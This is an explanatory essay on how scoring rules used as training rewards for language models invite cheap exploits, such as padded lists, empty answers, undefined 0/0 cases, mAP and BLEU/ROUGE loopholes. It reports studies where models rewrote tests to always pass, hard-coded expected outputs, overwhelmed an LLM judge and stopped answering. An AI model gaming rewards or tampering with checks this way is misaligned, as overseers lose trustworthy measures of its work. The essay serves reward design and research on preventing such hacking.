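# How the mathematical form of a scoring rule decides which exploits are cheap

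## What a scoring rule rewards and what makes an exploit cheap

A scoring rule is a fixed formula that takes an output, along with whatever the output should match or satisfy, and returns a number. An exam mark, for example, might give one point for each right answer and perhaps deduct something for wrong ones. Researchers have long used scoring rules to compare finished systems. Many now also use them to train language models, where the score is called a reward and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. A flaw that would only distort a ranking of finished systems changes the model when the rule is used as a reward, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including outputs that nobody had in mind when writing the formula.

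An exploit is a way of raising the score without doing the task better. If an exam gives a point for every correct item and takes nothing off for wrong ones, a candidate can write down everything that might be right. How easy such exploits are depends largely on the form of the rule, meaning what it counts, what it divides by and what it does when there is nothing to count.

### From a score to a changed model

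A language model writes by drawing one piece of text after another at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far, so the same question gets different answers on different tries. A policy is the model seen in this light, as a source of outputs with certain probabilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities in a loop: sample several outputs, score them, make the better ones likelier, sample again. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the quantity that training tries to raise as an expected reward:

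J = Σ p(output) × R(output)

J is the sum of each possible output's probability p times its reward R. The formula for R is fixed, so J rises only when probability moves towards outputs with a high R, regardless of why they scored well.

A reward can be simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, describes a reward made of two equally weighted rules. An accuracy rule checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, or runs a program against a set of test cases. A format rule checks that the model has put its reasoning between the required tags. During training with this reward, a model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

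DeepSeek's training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model produces a group of outputs, 64 in the earlier work and 16 in the later. The formula scores them all, and the group's mean reward becomes the yardstick. An output's advantage is its reward minus that mean. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage likelier and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage means a harder push. Suppose 4 of 16 outputs score 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The advantage is entirely a matter of how an output compares with its peers on the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If every output in the group earns the same score, all the advantages are zero and the group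 teaches nothing. (The full method also divides by length and by the spread of the rewards, with side effects of their own.)

### Six answers to one question

Many tasks ask for a set of items, such as the sources for a claim or the objects in a photograph. Two measures describe how good such a set is. Precision is the share of the items in the output that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct items that the output contains. With TP for correct items in the output, FP for wrong items in the output and FN for correct items missing from it:

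precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a model has to name Jupiter's four largest moons (Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto) but is sure of only Io and Europa. Here are six answers it could give.

| Output | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer: the 2 items it is sure of | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Flood: 20 items, including all 4 correct ones | 4/20 = 0.2 | 4/4 = 1.0 |
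| A single sure item | 1/1 = 1.0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Empty answer | 0/0, undefined | 0/4 = 0 |
| One correct item repeated ten times | depends on how the formula treats copies | depends on how the formula treats copies |
| The right words in scrambled order | unchanged, if the formula ignores order | unchanged, if the formula ignores order |

The honest answer is the one a designer would want from this model, given the information it has. Most other answers are degenerate outputs, which a model can produce without attempting the task.

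Suppose the reward is recall alone, and a group contains three honest answers and one flood. The rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.625, so the flood has an advantage of +0.375 and each honest answer has an advantage of −0.125. A training step on this group makes the model more likely to list twenty moons from across the solar system and less likely to name only the two it knows. The scorer measured recall correctly, since the flood contains all four correct moons.

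Scoring by precision alone lowers the flood's score to 0.2, but the single item now ties with the honest answer at 1.0. If the model is more likely to be right about one item than the other, naming only that item has the higher expected score. For example, a model that is right about Io 95% of the time and about Europa 85% of the time has an expected precision of 0.95 if it names Io alone and 0.90 if it names both. F-scores combine precision and recall in one number, and their weighting determines which of these answers scores highest.

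Precision is 0/0 for an empty answer, which is undefined, so the implementer has to choose a value. According to *sklearn.metrics.precision score*, a manual page for the popular Python library scikit-learn, the precision function by default returns 0 and a warning when the output contains no items. Users can choose 1 or "not a number" instead. If they choose 1, an empty answer receives the same precision-based reward as a perfect one.

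Defining every division by zero as 0 is not always safe either. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) points out that when lower values of the measure are better, this can make the undefined case attractive. The paper instead picks the constant so that landing in the undefined case is always a disadvantage.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of evaluation code, examined the official scorer for ConditionalQA, a question-answering benchmark. The scorer penalizes a wrong answer but leaves a missing one out of the denominator. A file with the right answer to all 285 development questions scores 1, and so does the same file with one answer deleted. By the same arithmetic, a system that answered one question correctly and skipped the other 284 would also score 1. The auditors' revised scorer counts every question and gives a missing entry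 zero. It can still give full credit to an explicit empty list when a question has no answer, because the empty list is then the correct response.

A designer can do all of these calculations in a few minutes, before any training, by writing out the full formula, including its settings for edge cases, and computing each degenerate output's score. If any of these scores matches or beats the honest answer's, the formula has an exploit.

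### What makes an exploit cheap

A scoring rule may allow an exploit that never appears in training. The model is likely to find an exploit by chance if it is cheap, meaning that it raises the score a lot for little effort.

An exploit's gain depends on how the rest of the group scores. In the example, the flood beats the honest answer because the honest answer names only half the moons. If the model had known all four, its honest answer would also have had a recall of 1.0, and the flood would have gained nothing. The incentive to exploit is therefore strongest on questions the model cannot yet answer.

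For a model, effort means how hard an output is to produce reliably. An empty answer takes no effort and a flood of output takes hardly any knowledge, but a small model may fail most of the time at an exploit that needs a precise structure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that this matters. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on scores from a language-model judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an output had a chosen irrelevant feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of itself or a set layout. They did eight runs across two datasets, and the feature took hold in six. In five of those six, its frequency rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps, and the exception was a run that rewarded the layout. When asked directly for each feature, the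 model produced the layout 66% of the time and the others 95% to 100% of the time.

A bigger bonus did not make up for the difficulty. With bonuses from 0.3 to 1.0, the layout's share of the high-scoring outputs took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. This finding comes from one hard feature and one small model, so it is suggestive at most. The exploit started anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and earlier for features that already tended to accompany good answers. For the two runs in which it never appeared, Wang and colleagues suspect the behaviour was too rare for the model to find in the time it had.

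Rarity matters because training can only strengthen what the model samples. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect had a model with roughly a billion parameters write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word, a different one in each run. The rarer the word was at the start, the longer it took to spread. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.81% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and took 18 steps to reach half, while "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 47.7% and still climbing when the run stopped at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safely ignored, provided the model produces it at all.

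The delay is roughly what we would expect from sampling. An output that a model produces 0.16% of the time has about a 2.5% chance of appearing in a group of 16, and nearly 10% in a group of 64. Until it appears, it has no advantage and training cannot act on it. Once it appears and scores well, later samples contain it a little more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce it. A language model is likely to produce short answers, long lists and repeated phrases now and then even without being rewarded for them, so rarity probably offers little protection against the degenerate outputs in the table.

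A low starting rate is still a poor predictor of when an exploit will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems and recorded the first step at which at least half the outputs cheated. Models that cheated more at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner. For the same starting model, the step varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of outputs per problem (more outputs could bring it forward, as the arithmetic above suggests). It also varied between repeats of the same run. Putting easy problems first led to earlier cheating than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because the hard problems then bunch together late in training, when correct solutions are scarce and compete less with cheating ones. In one set of tasks, the most common undeserved passes at first were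 wrong programs that happened to satisfy the visible tests, but a much rarer behaviour, writing the expected outputs directly into the code, eventually dominated.

### Exploits that a better formula does not remove

With the flood and the empty answer, the scorer works as written and every count in the formula is correct. A different formula would give these exploits lower scores. Other exploits corrupt the inputs to the formula, and changing the formula does not help against those. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar line between flawed reward signals, which call for a change in what earns reward, and loopholes in the task's environment, which call for repairs and constraints, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

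One such route is through errors by the verifier, the program or model that decides whether an answer is correct or a criterion is met. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports a case from its own training experiments. The agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the language model acting as judge, and the judge passed work that it should have failed. Adding a check on style stopped this. The problem came from the judge's errors rather than the formula, which rewarded passes as intended.

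Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why this kind of error persists. If the reward is 1 for every answer the verifier accepts, expected reward depends only on the total probability of acceptance, not on how that probability is split between correct and wrongly accepted answers. Reward can then rise while correctness falls, as happened in their experiment with a language model. They also prove that no monitor can detect the errors from the training record alone, however complete, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting them requires checking a sample of accepted answers by other means. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) attacks the verifier directly, before any model has trained on it. When a reward consists of a list of criteria, failures of the verifier are easily confused with failures in the design of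 the list. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits Mahmoud and colleagues with separating the two.

The remaining route is to tamper with the test itself. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one with the problem and one with the test, and let them rewrite both. One model learned to change the target to a number it could reach, and another replaced the test with a line that always reports success. A model that rewrites the test this way gets full points, however many a pass is worth.

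Tampering seems harder for models to discover than a flood. Only 2 of the 8 models learned it from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that hadn't learned it on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, before repeating the reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of those solutions cheated, because the filter kept every solution that passed the test, including those that had rewritten it. Several models now began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one eventually cheated in over 96% of its answers, though Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the researchers fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied only the share that cheated, cheating began sooner with 10% or 20% than with 5%.

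## Weighing omissions against false additions

In the example of Jupiter's moons, the list of twenty names scored best on recall alone, and naming only Io scored best on precision alone. If another name has probability p of being right, adding it raises expected recall whenever p is above zero. It raises expected precision only if p is higher than the expected precision of the list so far, so a model that starts with its surest name can't improve on that name's expected precision by adding others.

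### The F-beta score

The usual compromise is the F-beta score, which combines precision P and recall R using a weight b that the designer chooses:

F = (1 + b²)PR / (b²P + R)

Setting b = 1 gives F1, the plain harmonic mean. The role of b is easier to see when the same formula is written in the counts TP, FN and FP:

F = (1 + b²)TP / ((1 + b²)TP + b²FN + FP)

In the denominator, a missing item weighs b² times as much as a false one. At b = 2, one omission counts as much as four false additions, and at b = 0.5 the ratio is reversed. Below are the scores of three answers from the moon example at different weights.

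| Output | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer (2 names, both right) | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.526 |
| Flood (20 names, 4 right) | 0.238 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.714 |
| A single sure name | 0.625 | 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.270 |

Under F1, the honest answer scores twice as high as the flood. They tie at b = 2, and the flood scores higher at any greater weight. Someone who picks b = 2 because omissions are the more serious error therefore has no protection against this flood. A slightly shorter flood of nineteen names, including all four moons, scores 0.571 and beats the honest answer.

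The tie at b = 2 is easy to explain. Adding an item with probability p raises the expected score when

p > F / (1 + b²)

where F is the score of the list so far. For the honest answer at b = 2, the threshold is 0.556 / 5, or about 0.11. The flood adds eighteen names to the honest answer and two of them are right, which is also a rate of 0.11. Under F1 the threshold for the honest answer is one in three, so the eighteen extra names lower the score.

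F1 still rewards moderate padding. If the model can narrow the field to seven names that include all four moons, listing all seven earns 0.727, which beats the 0.667 for an honest answer. Whether that counts as an exploit depends on the task. Seven candidates may suit a user who will check each one, but they are a nuisance to someone who will copy the list into a textbook. The designer should set the weight b by this kind of judgement and can use the threshold to test the choice. The test is to work out how unsure an item can be before listing it stops raising the expected score, then ask whether a user would want such an item.

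### A model that knows nothing

The threshold result has a longer history in work on classifiers, programs that decide for each example whether a label applies. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that, for any b, no classifier scores higher than one that applies the best cut-off to the true probabilities, so changing b only moves the cut-off. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that, if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the best cut-off for F1 is half the highest F1 score the classifier can achieve. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the cut-off cannot exceed 0.5, and a model maximizing F1 never needs to be more than 50% sure of an item to include it. That may be too lenient for tasks in which a false item does real damage. By the same reasoning, setting b = 0.5 raises the ceiling to 0.8.

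The cut-off also falls as the model gets worse, and this has an awkward consequence. Lipton and colleagues consider a classifier that cannot tell the examples apart and gives every one the same probability q. If a examples are truly positive and the classifier labels c of them positive, the expected score is

expected F1 = 2cq / (a + c)

This grows with c however small q is, so the best policy is to label everything positive. In the moons example, a model might face a hundred candidate names with no idea which four are right. Naming four at random earns 0.04 on average, naming twenty earns 0.067 and naming all hundred earns 0.077. The gains are small, but the average score keeps rising as the model names more candidates. F1 therefore encourages a model to name everything when it knows nothing about the answer, as may happen on the hardest questions in its training set, although it discourages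 this when the model knows part of the answer.

Lipton and colleagues give an example from the labelling of biomedical articles, where the vocabulary has 26,853 labels, most of them rare. If a classifier has lost the information it needs to recognize a rare label, maximizing F1 for that label leads it to apply the label frequently, which they call far from desirable. They also point out that how probable an item must be to belong in the answer depends on the other items. An item with a probability of 0.1 should be included if all the others are less likely. If there are many other items with a probability of 0.5, the best achievable F1 is about 2/3 and the cut-off rises to about 1/3, so the same item should be left out.

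A designer who wants a fixed standard can use a sum instead of a ratio, with one point for each correct item and a deduction of c points for each false one. An item is then worth adding when p exceeds c / (1 + c), whatever else is in the list. With a deduction of a quarter of a point, the model should include items it is at least 20% sure of. The clueless model with its 4% candidates would then do best to list nothing, which is another degenerate output, though a less misleading one. (How to reward a model for declining to answer is a matter for the section on confidence.)

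### Tornadoes that nobody forecast

Silence can also earn the higher score under a formula that looks balanced. In 1884 John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. According to the counts that textbooks usually reproduce, 100 of the 2,803 forecasts predicted a tornado, and 28 of those were right. Finley missed another 23 tornadoes and correctly forecast no tornado 2,680 times, for a total of 2,708 correct forecasts, or 96.6%. Critics soon pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

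Percent correct gives the same credit for a correct "no" as for a correct "yes", and there were 54 times as many occasions without a tornado as with one. Finley's 72 false alarms lowered his score more than his 28 correct tornado forecasts raised it. Precision, recall and the F-scores avoid this because they leave out correct "no" answers. Finley's F1 is 0.37, against 0 for never forecasting a tornado and about 0.04 for always forecasting one.

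The same problem can arise whenever a reward gives points for correctly leaving items out. Tasks that ask for a set of items nearly always have far more wrong items than right ones, so an empty answer is correct about almost every item. A designer who wants to reward correct omissions should first check how much credit an empty answer would get.

### Floods in training

In several training runs, rewards based on recall have led models to flood their output with false additions. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained models to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools from a pool of 137. Each question came with a reference chain of two to six calls, 3.15 on average. One reward measured recall of the tool names in that chain, and another used F1, which also accounts for precision. With the recall reward, the model called tools indiscriminately and its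 F1 on tool names was 32.82 out of 100. With the F1 reward, it was 95.38.

The low figure is about what a complete flood would score. The model could take at most 16 turns and make one call in each. If it used all 16 and included every correct tool, its F1 would be 2 × 3.15 / (3.15 + 16), or 0.33. The limit on turns probably kept the flood from getting any bigger, but it didn't discourage the model from using every turn.

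*MaskSearch* (2025), a training framework for models that answer questions by searching, reports a similar experience with text. It initially based the reward on recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the model's answer. The model padded its answers with irrelevant information, making them much longer and, according to a language-model judge, much worse. A length penalty shortened the answers, but the model then used the permitted length to list candidate answers. We should expect this when a length limit is added to a recall score, because the model has to choose its guesses more carefully, but wrong guesses that fit within the limit still don't lower the score. The developers eventually used a language model's verdict as the reward, which beat the recall reward by 34.71 points and the penalized version by 19.48.

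A reward can measure recall under another name. *R1-Searcher* (2025), another project on search agents, tried a reward called "cover exact match", which accepts an answer if the correct one appears anywhere inside it. The model often wrote long answers that contained the right string along with a lot of extraneous material. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that its model also lengthened its answers to improve the chance of including the correct one, under a reward that it calls simply "exact match". This would not work under a strict exact match, where one extra word brings the score to zero, so the description makes sense only if the check was of the looser "cover" kind. *ZeroSearch* switched to F1 to stop the padding. A rubric made up mostly of points that an answer should mention has the same weakness, as the section on rubrics explains.

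### Boxes for objects that were not there

The most instructive example of a model adding many false answers comes from object detection, because the reward was not supposed to be a recall score. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that takes images and text, to draw boxes around objects listed in the prompt. They added one to three descriptions from other training samples to each list, so that a good answer would leave some of the listed objects out.

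The accuracy part of the reward was mean average precision (mAP), the standard measure in the field. A program matches the model's boxes with the true ones by how well they overlap, gives each category of object a score that depends on both the objects found and the false boxes, and averages those scores. The official evaluation code for COCO, a widely used detection dataset, leaves out any category that has no true object in the data it is scoring, so false boxes in that category don't lower the average. This does no harm on the full dataset, which contains all 80 of COCO's categories, but a reward scores one image at a time. If the prompt asks for dogs and kites and the picture contains only a dog, the model can draw any number of boxes labeled "kite" without lowering its score.

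The model learned to predict every category in the prompt, and its outputs grew longer and longer. The growth was especially dramatic in runs without the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Shen and colleagues responded by multiplying mAP by a factor they call odLength:

odLength = min(1, number of true boxes / number of predicted boxes)

An output with 20 boxes for 4 objects now keeps a fifth of its mAP. The researchers tested the models on a subset of COCO without the most crowded categories, and asked for all 80 categories every time so that false boxes counted.

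| Accuracy reward in training | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 |
| mAP × odLength | 21.1 | 67.34 | 43.84 |

Training on plain mAP lowered the model's mAP. Recall stayed about the same while precision fell by ten points, so the extra boxes did not help the model find more objects. A variant of the reward that used a single, looser standard of overlap did slightly worse still, at 11.4. With the factor, both precision and recall rose by at least ten points. The pattern was the same on OVDEval, a harder benchmark, where the overall score fell from 25.46 before training to 21.68 with plain mAP and rose to 31.01 with the factor. The model trained with the factor also began to reason about which objects were present before drawing boxes.

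Multiplying recall by such a factor always gives the smaller of precision and recall. In the moon example, the flood gets 0.2, the honest answer 0.5 and the single name 0.25, which is the right order. But the factor depends only on how many items there are, so wrong guesses lower the score only when they push the total above the true count. A model that adds two wild guesses to the honest answer has four names for four moons, so it loses nothing and may gain if a guess is right. The factor also needs a special rule for images that contain none of the requested objects, because the correct output then has no boxes and the formula becomes 0/0.

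The penalty may also make models cautious. Shen and colleagues note that precision improved more than recall at every model size and attribute this to the penalty. For their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, precision rose from 57.26 to 74.04 and recall only from 47.58 to 48.67. Counting false boxes in the absent categories would have been a more direct fix, because that is where the loophole was. Running the actual scoring code on a single training image, with an output that lists everything, would have revealed the problem before training, whereas scoring a whole dataset would not have.

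### One box around everything

Detection models sometimes fail in the opposite direction, drawing one large box around all the objects in a crowded scene instead of a box around each. Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, tested their model Rex-Omni for this failure on 200 images with an average of 91 objects each. After supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate correct examples, 20.5% of its outputs consisted of a single box covering more than 95% of the image.

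The model had not yet trained on any reward at that stage, although this resembles what a precision-only reward would produce. Jiang and colleagues blame the supervised training, in which the model always predicts the next piece of an answer from a correct beginning and so never has to determine the number of boxes on its own. They then trained the model with GRPO on an F1-style reward, and the share of oversized boxes fell to 3.5%.

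Their formula shows why F1 needs both precision and recall here. Each true box earns a credit equal to its overlap with the best-matching predicted box. Recall divides the total credit by the number of true boxes, and precision divides it by the number of predicted boxes. Suppose 91 objects of one kind together cover 40% of a picture, without overlapping, and the model draws one box around the whole picture. Each object's overlap with that box is tiny, but the credits add up to 0.4. Because there is only one predicted box, precision is also 0.4, a respectable score even though the box doesn't locate any of the objects. Recall is 0.4 / 91, or 0.004, and F1 is about 0.009. A reward based on precision alone could therefore have encouraged this habit, which the F1 reward nearly removed.

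### F1 against exact match for search agents

Designers usually reward agents that search for answers to short factual questions using either exact match or word-level F1. Exact match gives 1 if the answer matches the reference after minor tidying, such as removing capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Word-level F1 treats the answer's words as a set and gives partial credit for overlap with the reference.

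Exact match and F1 treat hedging differently. Suppose a model has narrowed the answer to two equally likely years. Naming one scores 0.5 on average under either reward. Naming both scores 0 under exact match, but under F1 it gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for a guaranteed 0.667. With three equally likely years, naming all three scores 0.5 under F1, while naming one scores 0.333 on average. This is a small-scale version of the clueless classifier, and it suggests that F1 should lead to slightly longer answers.

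Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found that agents rewarded by F1 learned not to answer. They trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 to search Wikipedia and answer questions, using PPO, an older relative of GRPO that compares each output with a learned prediction of its reward instead of with a group. Over the first 250 steps, answers had a mean length of 2.85 (presumably words or tokens) under F1 and 2.42 under exact match. The F1 runs later collapsed as the share of questions the agent answered dropped sharply, while its accuracy on those it did answer stayed fairly steady.

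To stop this, Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the F1 reward when the agent did not search and another 0.1 when it gave no answer. They then compared the three rewards on seven benchmarks and got the following averages:

| Reward in training | Exact match, 7B model | F1, 7B model | Exact match, 3B model | F1, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
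| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Plain F1 ranked last even when results were measured by F1. F1 with the penalties ranked first on every average, but for the larger model it beat exact match by only 0.007 in exact-match accuracy, and the tables include no measure of spread across repeated runs.

Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a missing answer scoring zero, the same as a wrong one, so the agent may as well avoid the effort of answering. But this is equally true of exact match, so it cannot explain why F1 collapsed in this comparison and exact match did not. If anything, exact match should be more vulnerable, because every wrong answer scores zero. Under F1, a wrong answer often shares a word or two with the reference and gets some credit, so answering usually scores higher than not answering. The zero for a missing answer may still be necessary for this kind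 of collapse, because a penalty for not answering would give the agent a reason to keep answering.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the collapse depends on the prompt and the training method as well as the reward. When the prompt required the agent to reason before every step, runs with exact match collapsed too. In an example from late in such a run, the agent keeps repeating a date between its reasoning tags but never submits it, which the paper also calls answer avoidance. With the shorter prompt and exact match, PPO was stable but GRPO often collapsed. The penalties make giving no answer score worse than a wrong answer, which would help regardless of what caused the collapse, so their success does not confirm the explanation. A run with exact match and the same two penalties would show how much of the final advantage comes from F1 rather than the penalties.

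Two other comparisons favour F1 without any penalty. *R1-Searcher* got better results from F1 than from exact match with a 7B model, but its exact-match reward gave −1 for a wrong answer, so the two rewards differed in more than partial credit. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model, with GRPO and varied only the reward: exact match, F1, or F1 with a floor of 0.1 for a well-formed answer that has no words in common with the reference. They ran each reward with three random seeds. At equal training length, exact match was the worst of the three for every seed, even when the models were evaluated by exact match. The plain F1 runs did not collapse, although giving no answer earned zero there too. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear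 what predicts the collapse.

Partial credit has an advantage for a weak model. Before training, this one answered 9.2% of the test questions exactly right. At that rate, a group of five attempts at a question contains no exact match 62% of the time, and exact-match scoring then gives the model nothing to learn from. F1 can still score a near miss above nonsense in many of those groups. A stronger model has fewer groups without an exact match, so it should gain less from partial credit, but the comparisons so far differ in too many other ways to show how strong a model must be before the drawbacks of partial credit outweigh its benefits.

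F1 gives partial credit for matching words, so it rewards some wrong answers. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, collected examples from their own search agent. For a composer born on 2 June 1943, the answer "June 3, 1943" scores 0.67 because two of its three words match, while "56,000" scores zero against a reference of "56000". The agent did much better when they replaced F1 with the verdict of an inexpensive language model. They also tried a small reward for ending with an answer, even a wrong one. It made almost no difference, though it should have helped if silence had been a problem. This fits the view that a penalty for silence, or a bonus for answering, matters only in runs that are heading for collapse. Since nobody can yet predict which runs those are, a small penalty for silence is a reasonable precaution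 when the agent could find an answer to every question, but it encourages guessing when some questions have no answer.

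## Deciding whether repetition and word order count

When the output is a sentence or longer text, the items to match are words, and the designer must also decide how much credit to give repeated words and whether the right words in the wrong order should score as well as a proper sentence. Researchers in machine translation, summarization and image captioning proposed answers to both questions between about 2002 and 2015, mostly to compare finished systems. Their formulas later became rewards, and some failed badly when used that way.

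### Capping the credit for copies

The usual method compares an output, called the candidate, with one or more references, which are good answers people wrote in advance. It compares their n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. In its simplest form, n-gram precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that occur anywhere in a reference.

Papineni and colleagues at IBM showed what is wrong with this in 2002, in the paper that introduced BLEU, a score for machine translation. Their candidate was "the the the the the the the" and one of their references was "The cat is on the mat". Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so its single-word precision is 7/7. Their remedy was clipping, which gives an n-gram credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference:

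clipped precision = Σ min(count in candidate, count in reference) / number of n-grams in candidate

The sum runs over the different n-grams in the candidate. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the candidate now scores 2/7. (With several references, the cap is the highest count in any one of them.)

Clipping removes the gain from extra copies of a word, but copies up to the cap still count. If a reference contains "the" at least twice, the candidate "the the" has a clipped single-word precision of 2/2. BLEU still gives it a low score because a brevity penalty lowers the scores of short candidates, and because the whole score is zero if the precision for runs of one, two, three or four words is zero. The cap also rises as references get longer. A reference of several sentences may contain "the" six times and "to" four times, which lets a candidate get credit for ten words that carry no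 information.

### Four ways to score the same words

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of scores for summaries. ROUGE-N is n-gram recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing by the length of the candidate gives precision. Lin's original evaluations used recall alone, while many later projects report F1.

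METEOR, a translation score that Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, proposed as an improvement on BLEU, treats order as a deduction. It pairs each word in the candidate with at most one word in the reference, which deals with copies much as clipping does. It then groups the matched words into chunks, each of which is a run that appears unbroken in both texts. "The president spoke to the audience" has two chunks when the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience". With P and R for the precision and recall of single words, the score is

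mean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³

score = mean × (1 − penalty)

The table below applies these rules to the reference "Io orbits Jupiter faster than Europa". Every candidate has six words, like the reference, so precision, recall and F1 are equal for each ROUGE score. The METEOR column counts only exact word matches.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
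|---|---|---|---|---|
| Io orbits Jupiter faster than Europa | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Io circles Jupiter faster than Europa | 0.833 | 0.600 | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Io orbits Jupiter slower than Europa | 0.833 | 0.600 | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Europa orbits Jupiter faster than Io | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.938 |
| Europa faster Io than Jupiter orbits | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Io Io Io Io Io Io | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

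All four rules give the repeated word a low score. Without clipping, the repeated word would have a single-word precision of 1. The scrambled sentence scores 1 on ROUGE-1, which ignores order, and 0 on ROUGE-2, because none of its pairs of adjacent words occurs in the reference. It scores 0.5 on METEOR, because the penalty for word order can cut the score by at most half.

Smaller changes of order are harder to deal with. Swapping the two moons makes the sentence false, yet the swapped version scores higher than the accurate paraphrase ("circles") under both ROUGE-1 and METEOR. ROUGE-2 scores them equally, and only ROUGE-L scores the paraphrase higher. METEOR's penalty is small because it cubes the ratio of chunks to matched words, so three chunks among six matched words lower the score by only 6%. METEOR can also match synonyms, which might raise the paraphrase's score. Lin's ROUGE-S counts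 every pair of words that appears in the same order in both texts, whatever the gap between them. It separates the two more clearly, scoring the paraphrase at 0.667 and the swapped version at 0.4. But no rule of this kind can tell "circles" from "slower", because each replaces one word of the reference and the scores are identical.

### Rearrangements that cost nothing

BLEU rewards word order only through n-grams of two or more words, so a translation can often be reordered without lowering its score. In 2006 Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed how many reorderings this can allow in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*. One of their examples was a machine translation of 18 words and punctuation marks about a prisoner on his way to a plane. Ten of its neighbouring pairs occurred in the references. Cutting the sentence between every pair that does not match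 leaves 18 − 10 = 8 blocks. Every longer match lies inside a block, so the blocks can go in any order without losing any matches. That gives 8! = 40,320 versions with at least the same score, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". Some longer sentences in the same evaluation had more than 10⁷³ such versions.

The choice of unmatched words also has no effect on BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues remark that the unmatched "when" and "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters" without changing the score.

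These rearrangements are less dangerous in training than they look. A scrambled translation usually gets the same score as the original, so training doesn't favor it, and a model that starts out writing fluent sentences will probably keep doing so. Some rearrangements happen to create new matches, but a model would have to find them by chance. Fewer rearrangements are also possible as translations improve, because a sentence with more matching pairs divides into fewer blocks.

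An exploit that raises the score is more worrying, and ROUGE had a simple one. In *Older versions of the ROUGEeval summarization evaluation system were easier to fool* (2007), Jonas Sjöbergh built summaries from a table of which words follow which in the source text, choosing each next word greedily. Every pair of neighbouring words in such a summary also occurs in the source, so many of the pairs appear in the reference summaries too. The summaries scored well but read poorly. Requiring correct pairs therefore stops a random scramble but not a text that is only locally plausible, which a language model can easily produce.

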